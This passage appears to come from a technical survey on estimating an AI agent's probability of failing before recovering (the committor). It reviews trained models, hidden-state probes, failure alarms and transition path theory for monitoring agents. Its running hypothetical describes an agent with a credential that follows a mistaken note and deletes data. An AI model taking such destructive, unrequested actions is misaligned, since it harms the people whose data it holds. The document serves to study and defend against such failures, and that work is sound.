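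*Reactive Flux Matching* (Aggarwal, Boffi and colleagues, 2026) avoids the assumption by training a neural network on complete paths from one set of states to the other. The network predicts the average velocity of the paths through each point, and following these velocities gives smooth routes between the two sets. Leaving out variables does not make the velocities wrong, because they are still averages over real transitions. A second network learns a score that rises along the routes. When the dynamics are Markov and look the same forwards and backwards in time, this score is log[q/(1 − q)]. Otherwise it still measures progress, but it is no longer a function of q.

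In tests on alanine dipeptide, a molecule with 22 atoms, 98% of the learned routes connected the two sets when the network used seven angles, compared with 77% when it used every atom's position. The molecule's shapes along the learned routes still differed noticeably from those in the simulated transitions. The method also assumes continuous motion, whereas agents move in discrete steps. The closest equivalent for an agent would be to count the net moves between each pair of labels in excursions that ended in failure.

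Such counts leave out every excursion that recovered, so they can show how failures happen but not how likely they are. In the four-state example, 95% of the excursions that end in deletion include the mistaken note. Someone who read only those runs would correctly identify the note as the main cause, but could not tell that most agents with both the credential and the note return to normal work without deleting anything.

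## Training a model to predict the committor

A trained model can estimate q from an agent's whole history, even for states that appear in no log. Chemists developed the training methods described here and tested them on molecules, so we can only infer how well they would work on language-model agents from what each method needs. Here u(x) denotes the model's estimate in state x. A program that checks the state can set u to exactly 0 on the safe set and 1 on the failure set, so the model only has to learn u for states in neither set.

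### Learning from outcomes

The simplest method trains on how runs ended. For each recorded intermediate state x, let y be 1 if the run went on to fail first and 0 if it returned to safety first. Training minimises the average of

−[ y log u(x) + (1 − y) log(1 − u(x)) ].

In a state with committor q, this average is −q log u − (1 − q) log(1 − u), which is smallest at u = q. A loss whose average is smallest at the true probability is called a proper scoring rule, and the squared error (y − u)² is also one.

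This method assumes very little. The starting states can come from any distribution that covers the intermediate states, and the model's input doesn't have to be a Markov state. If the input leaves out something relevant, u becomes the average of q over the states that produce the same input. But the method needs a lot of data, because every run has to continue until it reaches one of the two sets and then provides only a single yes or no. All the states in an excursion share that answer, so an excursion of 50 steps provides far less information than 50 independent examples.

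### Learning from later states

Shorter stretches of a run are enough if training uses the averaging equation for q. As in the earlier test for memory, each stretch lasts τ steps but stops at step σ if the run reaches either set first. Training minimises the average of

( u(x) − ū(state at step min(τ, σ)) )²,

where ū is a copy of the model that stays fixed during each update. Temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, trains value functions in the same way.

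In the four-state example, suppose u starts at 0 in both W (working around a block) and C (holding a credential), and τ is one step. The first round of training raises u(C) to 0.20 and leaves u(W) at 0. The second raises u(W) to 0.010, and the third brings u(C) to 0.202 and u(W) to 0.011, close to their true values. Information about deletions moves back one step per round, so a larger τ speeds up learning but requires longer stretches.

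The copy ū has to stay fixed. *Rare Event Analysis via Stochastic Optimal Control* (Du, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that the true committor q does not minimise the loss if training adjusts the estimates at both ends of each stretch. For a given x, the average squared difference is the square of the error we want to remove plus the variance of u at the later state, and training can reduce this variance by making u flatter than q.

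Unlike learning from outcomes, this method assumes that the model's input is a Markov state. In the earlier example of quick and slow excursions, an agent in C fails first 14% of the time, averaged over all its steps there. A model given only the label C would learn this 14% if trained on outcomes, but 30% if trained on single steps.

### Why the variational method fails for agents

A third kind of training minimises a functional, meaning a single number that depends on the whole function u. Its simplest form is the average of

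½ ( u(Xₙ₊₁) − u(Xₙ) )²

over a long run that has settled into its usual pattern, with u = 0 on one set and u = 1 on the other. The smallest possible value is the number of transitions per step from one set to the other. For a molecule, this needs only pairs of neighbouring states, and no run has to reach either set.

It also needs the dynamics to be reversible, which means that a recording of the system looks statistically the same when played backwards. If ρ(x) is the long-run share of time in state x, the condition is

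ρ(x) P(x,y) = ρ(y) P(y,x) for every pair of states.

To see why, set the derivative of the functional with respect to u(x) to zero. This gives

u(x) = ½ (average of u at the next step) + ½ (average of u at the previous step).

In a reversible system the two averages are equal, and we recover the equation for q. In an agent they can be very different. The four-state agent always enters C from W, but leaves it for S, W or F. The equation for C is therefore

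u(C) = ½ [0.20 u(W) + 0.20] + ½ u(W) = 0.60 u(W) + 0.10,

where the correct equation is q(C) = 0.20 q(W) + 0.20. Suppose that someone puts the agent back in S after each deletion. Over 89 average excursions, it then goes from W to C five times and from C to W once, and the equation for W becomes u(W) = 0.10 u(W) + 0.03 u(C). The table compares the solutions that each method would reach with unlimited data.

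| Training method | u(W) | u(C) |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes, or later states with ū fixed | 1.1% | 20.2% |
| Later states, adjusting both ends | 0.7% | 10.4% |
| Variational functional | 0.3% | 10.2% |

The functional underestimates the risk in C by half and the risk in W by more than two thirds, and more data would not help. A more complete description of the state makes the problem worse. If the state includes the agent's transcript, which grows at every step, no step can be reversed.

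Even for molecules, the functional has a second fault, which is that it ignores visits to either set between the two states it compares. Researchers often compare states many steps apart, because over short times a molecule's motion depends on its history as well as on the few variables used to describe it. During a long gap, the molecule may enter one of the sets and leave again. *An exact multiple-time-step variational formulation for the committor and the transition rate* (Lorpaiboon, Weare and Dinner, 2025) corrects this with a new loss. If the molecule touches either set during the gap, the loss compares u at the start with the value on the first set reached, and u at the end with the value on the last set left. It also counts complete transitions within the gap. With these changes, the true committor minimises the loss for any gap length.

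They tested it on a 208-microsecond simulation of Trp-cage, a small, fast-folding protein. With a gap of 10 microseconds, the model trained with the old loss gave almost the same value to every intermediate state, and its mean squared error was 0.10. With the new loss, the error was 0.0008. The new loss also led to the observed folding rate of 0.077 per microsecond, but this is weaker evidence because the rate formula relies heavily on counting transitions when the gap is so long. The formula gave 0.087 even for the nearly constant committor from the old loss.

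The new loss still requires reversible dynamics and data from equilibrium. Comparing u with the set the molecule last left is valid only because, in a reversible system, the chance of having last come from a set equals the chance of going there next. If we drop that comparison and hold the later estimate fixed, we are again learning from later states, which does work for agents.

### Steering runs towards failure

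Two methods from 2026 do remove the need for reversibility. They also deal with a practical problem, which is that ordinary simulations rarely visit the states between the two sets. Both use the current estimate of q to steer simulations there, learn from the steered runs, and then steer with the improved estimate. In a system with discrete steps, ideal steering replaces each transition probability P(x,y) by

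P(x,y) q(y)/q(x).

For the four-state agent, this raises the W-to-C transition probability from 5% to 90% and the C-to-F probability from 20% to 99%. Every steered run from W then ends in deletion, and these runs take the same routes in the same proportions as the ordinary runs that end in deletion.

Du and colleagues steer a simulated particle in the direction that increases log q fastest. Because log q is infinite on the first set, they train with ξ + (1 − 2ξ)q in place of q, where ξ is a small positive number. Their loss corrects for the steering, so training can reuse runs steered by an earlier estimate of q. The loss applies to continuous random motion, reversible or not, if the forces and noise strength are known.

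In a test system with a permanent circulating current, which makes it irreversible, the better of the two losses gave an average error in q of 0.0046, compared with 0.017 for learning from later states in unsteered simulations. In a system with a periodically changing force, the errors were 0.006 and 0.011, respectively. The largest test was chignolin, a small protein, in water, with 6,468 atoms in total. Steered training was more accurate after 10 nanoseconds of simulated time than unsteered training was after 1,000.

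He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Pharos*, also use the random kicks that the simulation applied. Without steering, their loss is the average square of

u(end) − u(start) − sum of (slope of u) × (random kick).

For the true committor and very small time steps, this is zero along every path, not just on average. The kicks account for all the random variation in q, so one run from each starting point is enough. With steering, the formula has another term for the added push.

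For the small molecule alanine dipeptide, Pharos needed about as much simulation as unsteered training. For Trp-cage in water, a system of more than 10,000 atoms, it needed 17 to 36 times less simulation. In a test with a small molecule leaving a larger host molecule, its predictions for 335 configurations had a 0.94 correlation with direct simulation results. All the molecular tests included friction and applied random kicks only to velocities, and neither paper proves that its loss has a unique solution under that kind of noise.

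Agents lack some of what these losses need. Du and colleagues also give a version for Markov chains, but it contains an average of u over all possible next states. An operator who runs the model can calculate the probability of any particular action, but can't list every possible action, and nobody knows the probabilities of a website's responses. The Pharos loss needs the slope of u with respect to position and velocity, and text and files have neither. (A model's internal activations are continuous, but they don't come with an equation of motion.)

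There is a substitute for the recorded kicks. An operator can restore a saved state x twice, let the agent take one step each time, and call the results y₁ and y₂. The average of

( u(x) − u(y₁) ) ( u(x) − u(y₂) )

is the square of the error in the averaging equation, without the extra variance. It costs two runs per state instead of one, and training can then adjust all the estimates.

Steering can also work without a known noise model. In a sandbox, the agent could propose several actions, and a program could choose one with probability proportional to its u. To correct for this, the program multiplies the run's weight by the average u of the proposals divided by the u of the chosen one. Suppose four proposals have u = 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.17. The program picks the last one 85% of the time and multiplies the weight by 0.05/0.17, or 0.29. If it picks one of the others, it multiplies the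 weight by 5. The expected multiplier is 1, so weighted averages over many runs still describe the unsteered agent.

### Choosing where to start new runs

Another way to spend simulation time well is to start runs from intermediate states that the current estimate picks out. AIMMD (Artificial Intelligence for Molecular Mechanism Discovery) does this for shooting, the method of running a simulation forwards and backwards in time from one point to find a path between the two sets. The two runs are usually most likely to form such a path when q is near ½. AIMMD repeats four steps:

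1. Start several runs from each of a number of configurations, and record which set each run reaches first.
2. Train a network to output ℓ(x) = log[u(x)/(1 − u(x))], the logit of u, by minimising the sum of log(1 + exp(s ℓ(x))) over all runs. Here s is −1 if the run reached the second set first and +1 otherwise. This is the outcome loss from above in another form.
3. Choose new configurations with u close to ½.
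4. Start runs from these and train again.

Each path in the original method starts from a point on the previous one, so successive paths resemble each other, and the search can stay on one route for a long time. Negedly, Falkner and colleagues avoid this by training a second network to generate new configurations near any chosen value of u (*Correlation-Free Transition Path Sampling through Shooting Point Generation Guided by Committor Learning*, 2026). They use it to generate independent starting points near u = ½.

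This oversamples paths that spend a long time near ½, because they have more points from which a run could have started. To correct for it, Negedly and colleagues give each path the weight

1 / Σ exp( −a (u(xᵢ) − ½)² ),

where the sum runs over the configurations on the path and a sets how closely the starting points cluster around ½. A path with twice as many points near ½ gets about half the weight.

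Negedly and colleagues tested the method on a particle in two dimensions and on a chain of seven beads. The quality of the generated configurations stopped improving after about ten rounds for the particle and five for the chain. The predictions for the chain agreed closely with measurements from 1,000 runs per configuration. Once trained, the method outperformed standard shooting by orders of magnitude. But both systems are very small, and they expect the generator to become less efficient as the number of dimensions grows.

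| Step for a molecule | Equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|
| Run forwards from a chosen state | Restore a snapshot and let the agent continue |
| Run backwards from the same state | None, but the log shows how the agent got there |
| Generate new states from a known energy function | None, so take snapshots during continuations |
| Choose starting states by their predicted q | The same |
| Correct for the choice of starting states | Record the probability of choosing each snapshot |

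Starting runs from states with q = ½ is a good way to find complete transitions, but some agents, including the four-state one, have no such state. A value near ½ means that the outcome is uncertain, even if the estimate of q is precise. Once 1,000 continuations from a state have given about 500 failures, more of them will improve the estimate little. An operator could instead train several models on different parts of the data and start new runs where their predictions differ most, comparing them on the logit scale if small risks matter.

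Choosing which states to run continuations from does not bias u if the choice depends only on the model's input, because the outcome loss works for any distribution of starting states. Averages over states do need correcting. Suppose a log contains 1,000 snapshots from W and 50 from C, in proportion to how often the agent visits them, and we run one continuation from each of 50 snapshots of each kind. We would expect about 10.7 failures in the 100 continuations. But each continuation from W represents 20 snapshots and each from C represents one, so with those weights the average risk in an intermediate state is 2.0%.

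Repeated rounds can also miss a route entirely. Negedly and colleagues warn that their generator is unlikely to find regions missing from the initial data. *Following the Committor Flow* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar loop with the variational functional, for molecules with reversible dynamics. It traces paths in both directions from states near q = ½ and stops when the distribution of samples hardly changes between rounds. For trialanine, a small peptide, this method found 21 pathways, where an earlier study had found five. The stopping rule would be easy to apply to agents, but a stable distribution can't rule out a route that no round has visited. Starting some continuations from randomly chosen states in ordinary runs is therefore worthwhile.

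### Rare failures

When most excursions recover, a model can achieve a low loss while getting the dangerous states wrong. How heavily those errors are penalised depends on the scoring rule. Squared error penalises a prediction of 0.1% for W, where q is 1.1%, about as much as a prediction of 51% for a state where q is 50%. Logarithmic loss penalises the error in W about 85 times as much as the error in the other state.

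The logit helps for a similar reason. The committors of W and C differ by a factor of 18, and their logits are −4.5 and −1.4. A risk of one in a million has a logit of −13.8, which a network can output as easily as any other number. For the chain of beads, Negedly and colleagues conditioned their generator on the logit because it made training more stable.

Learning from later states works less well when q is small. A version reviewed by He and colleagues compares logarithms, which keeps it sensitive to relative errors when q is close to zero. But it needs the logarithm of an average over many runs from each state, and the original work used 100. With too few runs, the estimate is too low, and the error is largest where q is small.

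A common remedy for imbalance is to train on all the failures and only some of the recoveries. If we keep one recovery in 20, the odds of failure in the training data are 20 times too high, and the model learns failure probabilities of 18.5% for W and 83.5% for C. Subtracting log 20, or about 3.0, from every logit restores the correct values, but the correction is exact only if we chose examples by outcome alone. Rebalancing also adds no information about failures, so if the log contains three failures, the model has only three examples to learn from, however often training repeats them.

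### Checking predictions on new continuations

The test data should come from tasks absent from the training data, because neighbouring steps of one run are nearly identical and share an outcome. Leaving out a whole kind of task is also useful. In an equivalent test on pairs of ions separating in water, He and colleagues trained five networks, each without one type of ion, and the predictions for the excluded ions remained correlated with direct measurements.

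Doubling every prediction leaves the correlation unchanged, so calibration needs a separate check. To check it, Lorpaiboon and colleagues sort predictions into 20 bins of equal width between 0 and 1 and compare the average prediction in each bin with the observed frequency. The first bin, from 0 to 5%, would be too wide for rare failures. In the earlier example with a mistaken note in the agent's plan, it would hold both values of q(W), 2.1% with the note and 0.1% without it. Bins of equal width on the logit scale would separate them. In a bin with an average prediction of 1%, a twofold error would usually show up only after about 1,000 continuations, which should give around 10 failures.

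A model can be well calibrated and still useless. One that predicted 2.0% for every intermediate state would pass the test in the four-state example, because that is the average risk. To measure the error in individual states, we can run two continuations from each test state, with outcomes y₁ and y₂, and average

( u − y₁ ) ( u − y₂ ).

The two outcomes are independent given the full state, so this average equals the mean squared difference between u and the true q. Lorpaiboon and colleagues apply the same formula to a single long run, taking one outcome from the future and the other from the past. That again relies on reversibility, so for an agent both outcomes have to come from restarts.

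## Reading the committor from internal activations

The models in the last section took molecular configurations, text or lists of features as input. For a language-model agent, the input can also be the internal activations that the model computes while predicting the next token from its context. At every token position, each layer adds to a running vector called the residual stream, which has 2,048 entries in the coding agents discussed below. The vector at the last token draws on the whole context, so every step of a run produces a learned summary of the history without extra computation. A probe is a small model trained to estimate a quantity, here q, from these vectors.

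Activations may also hold plans that have not yet appeared in the output. Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, trained probes to predict whether an agent's code would pass all its tests a given number of steps later. For one agent, the AUROC on two benchmarks fell from about 0.77 and 0.82 for the current code to about 0.55 and 0.65 for the code 25 steps later (0.5 is chance). Probes on the middle layers worked best. *ParaScopes* (2025) found a shorter horizon in ordinary text, comparable to seeing 5 to 10 tokens ahead, with most of the information at 60–80% of the model's depth.

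Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* that activations are a fixed function of the text the model has processed, so an ideal reader of the same text would do at least as well as any probe. Real readers fall short of this ideal. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026) trained a copy of a reasoning model to predict, from one run, how often new runs would give the same answer. The trained copy was more accurate than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same text. Training only a small output layer on top of the unchanged copy worked less well, so an ordinary probe may miss some of the available information.

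Activations also leave out anything the agent hasn't seen, such as a background process that doesn't appear in its transcript, so the list of side effects used to define the safe set is still worth adding as an input.

### The recipe

1. Choose where to read. A middle layer at the last token of the agent's turn is a reasonable start, but it is best to compare several layers.
2. Pool the vectors if single readings are noisy, by averaging over recent steps or feeding them to a recurrent network.
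3. Fit a logistic probe, u = 1/(1 + exp(−(w·h + b))), where h is the pooled vector. The weights w and the constant b minimise the outcome loss from the last section, plus a penalty on large weights, because there may be more weights than failures.
4. Use either the run's final outcome or the share of continuations that failed as the target.
5. Keep all runs of a task on the same side of the split between training and test data.

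Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, follow this recipe with final outcomes. They take readings from four layers after 1, 3, 5 and 10 turns. They use fixed turn numbers because a reading taken a quarter of the way through a run leaks the run's length, which is unknown until the run ends. One monitor they rebuilt had an AUROC of 0.63 at the quarter mark and 0.57 after a similar but fixed number of turns.

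Averaging the outcomes of K continuations gives a target with the same mean as a single outcome but 1/K of the noise variance. Levy and colleagues took their targets from ten runs per prompt. Those runs began from the prompt, so the result isn't a committor, but the same training would work with continuations from saved states.

### When one outcome per run is enough

As the last section showed, the outcome loss is smallest at the true probability, even though every label is 0 or 1. Subhnil and colleagues prove that when a run's final outcome is copied to every step, the best possible probe therefore gives the average outcome over all steps with the same activations. This average equals the true continuation probability if the activations keep everything in the history that bears on the outcome.

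If they don't, long runs count for more, because they contribute more steps, as the slow excursions did in the earlier example.

Some common training choices also change the predicted risk of failure. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe meant to raise early alarms for robot-control models. The probe's training loss multiplies the weight of failure steps by the ratio of success steps to failure steps. When failures are rare, this inflates the predicted risk, as leaving out recoveries does.

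They also drop every step of a failed run after the first visible mistake, which improved early detection on their largest benchmark. But when the robot makes the same mistake and recovers, they keep all the steps and label them 0. The training examples of states just after a mistake therefore come mostly from runs where the robot recovered, so the probe will underestimate the risk in those states. Neither choice matters much if the score is only used to trigger an alarm, but estimating the committor requires the original weights and all the steps.

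Even a probe that is calibrated overall can be badly wrong about particular states. Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe on the final outcomes of Qwen3 reasoning models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on hard mathematics problems. They also restarted incorrect solutions from about every second step, usually 8 times, and used the continuations to estimate the chance of success. Some solutions were lost partway, with the estimate falling to 10% or less and staying there. Others remained recoverable throughout but still ended in a wrong answer.

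At the final step, the larger model's probe gave at least a 50% chance of success to 81% of the solutions that had become unrecoverable partway through, compared with 47% of those that stayed recoverable. A probe trained on the same layers, with continuation rates as labels, reversed this pattern, but its design differed in other ways too, so the labels may not be the only reason.

Locating the step where a solution was lost was harder still. For the smaller model, a probe trained on that task failed in all ten attempts to beat a rule that always picks the same fraction of the solution's length. These steps typically came 70% of the way through. Averaging five probes beat the rule in one of two versions. The labels are rough because they rest on 4 to 16 continuations per step, so the activations may contain more information than these probes recovered.

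They also found that a probe trained on continuation rates had a larger mean absolute error than always predicting zero. This is weaker evidence against probes than it seems, because absolute error can favor predicting zero over predicting the true chance of success. For example, if the true chance is 5% and we measure it with 8 continuations, none succeeds about two-thirds of the time. On average, predicting the correct 5% gives an absolute error of 0.066, while predicting zero gives 0.050. Average squared error is lowest when the prediction equals the true chance.

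### Robot failures before the point of no return

*Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, by Rogers, Lin and Brown, tests whether a probe can predict failure while the robot could still recover. A simulated robot controlled by the model OpenVLA attempted ten household tasks 50 times each and succeeded in 51.6% of the attempts. The probe's input was the residual stream at the first layer, averaged over the image tokens and the last 40 steps. Activations this early in the model probably reflect the camera image more than any plan. A second version of the probe first split the activations into 2,048 sparse features, with at most 64 active at a time.

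Over all steps of the 95 test runs, including steps where the robot was already beyond recovery, AUROC was 0.80 for the raw activations and 0.81 for the sparse features. When failed runs were cut off before the point of no return, AUROC fell to 0.65 for the raw activations and 0.71 for the sparse features. The 95% intervals for these lower scores, 0.57 to 0.74 and 0.62 to 0.79, overlap so much that the sparse features may have no real advantage.

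The point of no return is itself uncertain because each estimate of recoverability came from only four continuations. One success in four is compatible with a true chance anywhere from about 5% to 70%, and a state with a 20% chance of recovery would produce no successes in four continuations 41% of the time. The comparison included only 25 failures, partly because Rogers and colleagues excluded late ones, where continuations fail simply because time runs out.

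The continuations also came from a slightly different agent, because they sampled actions at random, while the original runs always used the model's top-ranked action. In one run the robot was stuck against the roof of a microwave, and it got free in some of the continuations.

An alarm went off when the predicted chance of failure, based on the sparse features, reached a threshold at two consecutive evaluations:

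| Threshold | Successful runs with an alarm | Failed runs with an alarm before the point of no return | Median lead time before that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

The highest threshold missed two thirds of the failures that an operator might have prevented. Sudden jumps in the prediction were not very useful as warnings, because 83% of them came after estimated recoverability had fallen to 10% or less.

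### Hard tasks and failing runs

A probe can get a good AUROC by recognising hard tasks, without detecting anything about how a run is going. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues illustrate this with two bug-fixing tasks from the Django web framework. An agent attempted each task ten times, solving one nine times and the other once. Their predictor uses only the identity of the task, giving every attempt at the easy task a failure score of 0.1 and every attempt at the hard task 0.9. AUROC compares each of the ten failed runs with each of the ten successful ones. The failed run has the higher score in 81 of these 100 pairs and ties in 18. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.9.

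| Failed run from | Successful run from | Pairs | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | Easy task | 81 | 81 |
| Hard task | Hard task | 9 | 4.5 |
| Easy task | Easy task | 9 | 4.5 |
| Easy task | Hard task | 1 | 0 |

The total is 90 points out of 100, an AUROC of 0.90. Within either task it is exactly 0.5. In general,

pooled AUROC = w × (AUROC within tasks) + (1 − w) × (AUROC between tasks),

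where w is the share of pairs in which both runs attempted the same task with the same model. Here w is 0.18, but it shrinks as the number of tasks grows. In the collections of agent runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, it was below 0.0007. At that value, going from no information about individual runs to perfect information would raise the pooled AUROC by less than 0.0004.

The table compares predictors on about 80,000 runs of SWE-agent with three Llama-3 models.

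| What the predictor uses | Pooled AUROC | AUROC within tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on the same task, nothing from the run | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| Behaviour in the first 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| Behaviour in the first 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |

Hidden-state probes did no better early on. Over the first ten turns, their average AUROC within tasks was 0.509 for one coding agent and 0.513 for another, and the test on the second agent was precise enough to rule out values above about 0.55. These runs came from the collection used by Silva and colleagues, who pooled their AUROCs across tasks, so part of the apparent foresight in their results may be task difficulty. A probe could, however, identify the code repository from the activations, with an AUROC of up to 1.00.

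We can make a similar check on the robot study, whose ten tasks had success rates from 12% to 80%. Ranking all 500 runs only by their task's failure rate gives an AUROC of 0.70. The probe's AUROC before the point of no return is 0.71. That figure comes from a smaller set of runs, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but the probe's score may reflect little about individual runs beyond their task. The study split its data by run instead of by task, and the camera image shows which task the robot is doing. For three of the four sparse features most strongly linked to failure, the 30 highest-scoring runs all came from the task with the 12% success rate, placing two moka pots on a stove. The fourth feature is more promising because it appeared in four tasks, often when the robot had stalled near an object.

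*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) found the same gap in a reasoning model. A probe on the first four tokens of the model's solutions to mathematics problems had an AUROC of 0.849 when problems were pooled, but 0.496 within problems. A new probe, trained after subtracting each problem's average activations, reached 0.556 at token 32. Most of this small signal came from three problems where failures were rare. In two of them, the failed attempts were much shorter than the successful ones, as if the model had answered without reasoning.

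*Doomed from the Start* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. Its probes predicted the failure of small models in a text-based crafting game with AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.86 after one round. Those figures pool many episodes, so differences in task difficulty could account for them. In a simulated online shop, AUROC rose from 0.59 after one round to 0.90 after three. That rise is harder to explain by difficulty alone, although the episodes still running after three rounds may be a different mix. The result also fits Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' finding, across 17 models, that the failures of weaker agents were easier to predict. Their within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model and below 0.5 for the two strongest.

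Task difficulty properly affects q, because an agent on a hard task does have a higher chance of failing it. At the start of a run, every attempt at the same task has the same q, so even the true committor would have a within-task AUROC of 0.5. Later it may not be much higher. If half the runs of a task have reached states with q = 0.45 and the other half states with q = 0.55, the true committor has a within-task AUROC of only 0.55. The low early scores could therefore mean either that the probes are poor or that the runs have hardly diverged yet, and distinguishing the two requires continuations.

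For harmful acts, the equivalent of a hard task may be a task that gives the agent access to a production database. An operator can use a probe that detects such tasks to choose which runs to watch, but not to decide when to step in.

### What a probe has to show

A probe that estimates the committor should be calibrated within each task. To test this, take pairs of states from different runs of the same task, at the same step, with predictions u₁ and u₂ and outcomes y₁ and y₂. Then calculate

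average of (y₁ − y₂)(u₁ − u₂) ÷ average of (u₁ − u₂)².

The result should be close to 1. A value of 0.3 means the predicted differences between runs are about three times too large, and 0 means they are noise. If the probe gives every run of a task the same value, the denominator is 0 and the probe does not distinguish between those runs.

"Calibrated" can also have a weaker meaning, in which the alarm's error rates are guaranteed but the score behind it need not be a probability. Podolinsky and colleagues choose an alarm threshold that, with 90% confidence, limits the rate of false alarms and guarantees a minimum rate of early detection. For most of the limits they tried, their method found a suitable threshold in 7 to 10 of 14 test set-ups. When it found one, both guarantees held every time on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the limit on false alarms held in only 40–86% of cases.

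The share of flagged runs that go on to fail also depends on how common failure is. About 58% of all runs in the data failed, so an alarm that flags at most 20% of successful runs and catches at least 35% of failing runs early would be right at least 71% of the time. If 1% of runs failed, the same rates would guarantee only 1.7%.

Comparing a probe with continuations is a stricter test because it checks individual states. The formula from the last section, the average of (u − y₁)(u − y₂) over two continuations per state, measures the probe's squared error. A useful probe should have a lower error than a predictor that gives every state its task's average. If q is 0.4 in half of a task's states and 0.6 in the others, the task average has a squared error of 0.01. Measuring that error to within 0.005 takes about 5,000 continuations at two per state, or about 1,000 at eight per state if the formula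 is averaged over all pairs.

Finally, the estimates have to remain valid after an update to the agent. An update can change q without changing what the activations represent, in which case a probe still detects that the agent holds a credential but gives the old risk. It can also rearrange the activations, so that the probe's old weights no longer correspond to any particular property. Silva and colleagues moved their probes between benchmarks with only a modest loss for most properties, but they kept the same underlying model, so their result doesn't show whether probes still work after an update.

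Podolinsky and colleagues note that their probe takes about seven seconds to train, which makes it quick to retrain whenever the robot's model changes. But retraining also requires labelled runs of the new agent, and if failures are rare, collecting enough runs may take a long time.

A few continuations can at least show that an old probe is out of date. Suppose an update lowers q(C) in the four-state example from 0.20 to 0.05. Forty continuations of the new agent from C would produce three or fewer failures 86% of the time, compared with 3% if q(C) were still 0.20. As with any restart, the snapshots should come from the new agent's own runs.

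## Computing failure rates and routes with transition path theory

An estimate of q gives the risk in one state, but an operator may also want to know how often an agent will fail over months of ordinary work, and by which routes. Transition path theory gives both. *Transition Path Theory for Markov Jump Processes* (Metzner, Schütte and Vanden-Eijnden, 2009) extended the theory from continuous motion to systems that jump between separate states, without assuming reversible dynamics. The formulas below follow Helfmann and colleagues' version for systems that move in discrete time steps.

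### The past and the long run

Besides q, the theory needs the long-run distribution ρ(x), which is the share of all steps that the agent spends in state x over a very long period. It satisfies

ρ(x) = Σ ρ(y) P(y,x),

where the sum runs over all states y, because the share of steps spent in x equals the share of steps that lead to x.

The theory also needs the backward committor q⁻(x), the probability that an agent now in x was last in the safe set rather than the failure set. It is 1 on the safe set and 0 on the failure set. For an intermediate state it is an average over the possible *previous* states:

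q⁻(x) = Σ [ρ(y) P(y,x) / ρ(x)] q⁻(y).

The term in square brackets is the probability that the agent came from y, given that it is now in x. Dividing by ρ(x) causes numerical trouble when the agent rarely visits x. *From high-dimensional committers to reactive insights* (Strand, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by solving directly for the product ρ(x) q⁻(x), and applies the method to a model of a genetic switch with several million states.

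Call an excursion that starts in the safe set and ends in failure a failing excursion. The share of all steps that the agent spends in x during failing excursions is the reactive density,

m(x) = ρ(x) q⁻(x) q(x).

The number of moves from x to y per step that belong to failing excursions is the reactive current,

f(x,y) = ρ(x) q⁻(x) P(x,y) q(y).

The factors in the second formula are, from left to right, the probabilities that the agent is in x, that it came from the safe set, that it moves to y, and that from y it fails before returning to safety. Multiplying them relies on the Markov property.

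### Deriving the failure rate

A failing excursion can't begin or end in an intermediate state, so the current into such a state must equal the current out of it. The formulas confirm this. By the averaging equation for q, the current out of x is

ρ(x) q⁻(x) Σ P(x,y) q(y) = ρ(x) q⁻(x) q(x).

By the equation for q⁻, the current into x is

q(x) Σ ρ(y) q⁻(y) P(y,x) = q(x) ρ(x) q⁻(x),

which is the same.

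Any surface that separates the safe set from the failure set divides the states into two groups. The net current through the surface is the current out minus the current in, summed over all states in the group that contains the safe set. Moves within the group cancel in this sum because each counts once as outflow and once as inflow. Intermediate states contribute nothing. Safe states contribute only outflow, because q = 0 there and no failing excursion leads back into them. The net current through *any* separating surface therefore equals the current out of the safe set, which is the failure rate ν, the number of failing excursions that begin per step.

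*Flows in Complex Networks* (Cameron and Vanden-Eijnden, 2014) states this result for reversible networks. *Computing committors via Mahalanobis diffusion maps with enhanced sampling data* (Evans, Cameron and Tiwary, 2022) gives the equivalent for continuous motion. *Galerkin Approximation of Dynamical Quantities using Trajectory Data* (2018) derives the rate for discrete steps using both committors, so its derivation doesn't require reversibility.

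The most convenient surface is the one immediately around the safe set. There q⁻ = 1, and the rate becomes

ν = Σ ρ(x) P(x,y) q(y), with x in the safe set and y outside it.

The failure rate is the frequency of leaving the safe set multiplied by the mean committor of the exit state, the first state outside the set. In other words, the number of failures is the number of excursions times the share that fail. This holds for any process, Markov or not, if the mean committor equals the true share. The formula is useful because restarts or a trained model can estimate that share before any failure has happened in production.

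### The four-state agent

In the original example, the agent stayed in F forever after deleting data. To get a long-run distribution, suppose instead that an operator puts the agent back in S one step after each failure. The equations for ρ then give ρ(S) = 89 ρ(W), ρ(C) = 0.05 ρ(W) and ρ(F) = 0.01 ρ(W). These shares must add up to 1, so ρ(W) = 1/90.06.

The agent leaves S on 0.01 × 89/90.06 of all steps, and q(W) is 1/89, so

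ν = (0.89/90.06) × (1/89) = 1/9,006.

The agent fails once every 9,006 steps on average. In a typical stretch of that length, it spends 8,900 steps in S, 100 in W, 5 in C and 1 in F. The table shows the average number of moves in such a stretch. q⁻ is 1 in W and C because every excursion starts from S.

| Move | All moves | Moves on failing excursions |
|---|---|---|
| S to W | 89 | 1 |
| W to C | 5 | 1.011 |
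| C to W | 1 | 0.011 |
| C to F | 1 | 1 |

The net reactive current from W to C is 1.011 − 0.011 = 1, the same as from S to W and from C to F. The raw counts aren't equal across these steps, because most agents that enter W or C go back to normal work.

Dividing the total reactive density by the rate gives the average length of a failing excursion between the two sets. In this example it is 2.1 steps, which leaves little time to respond.

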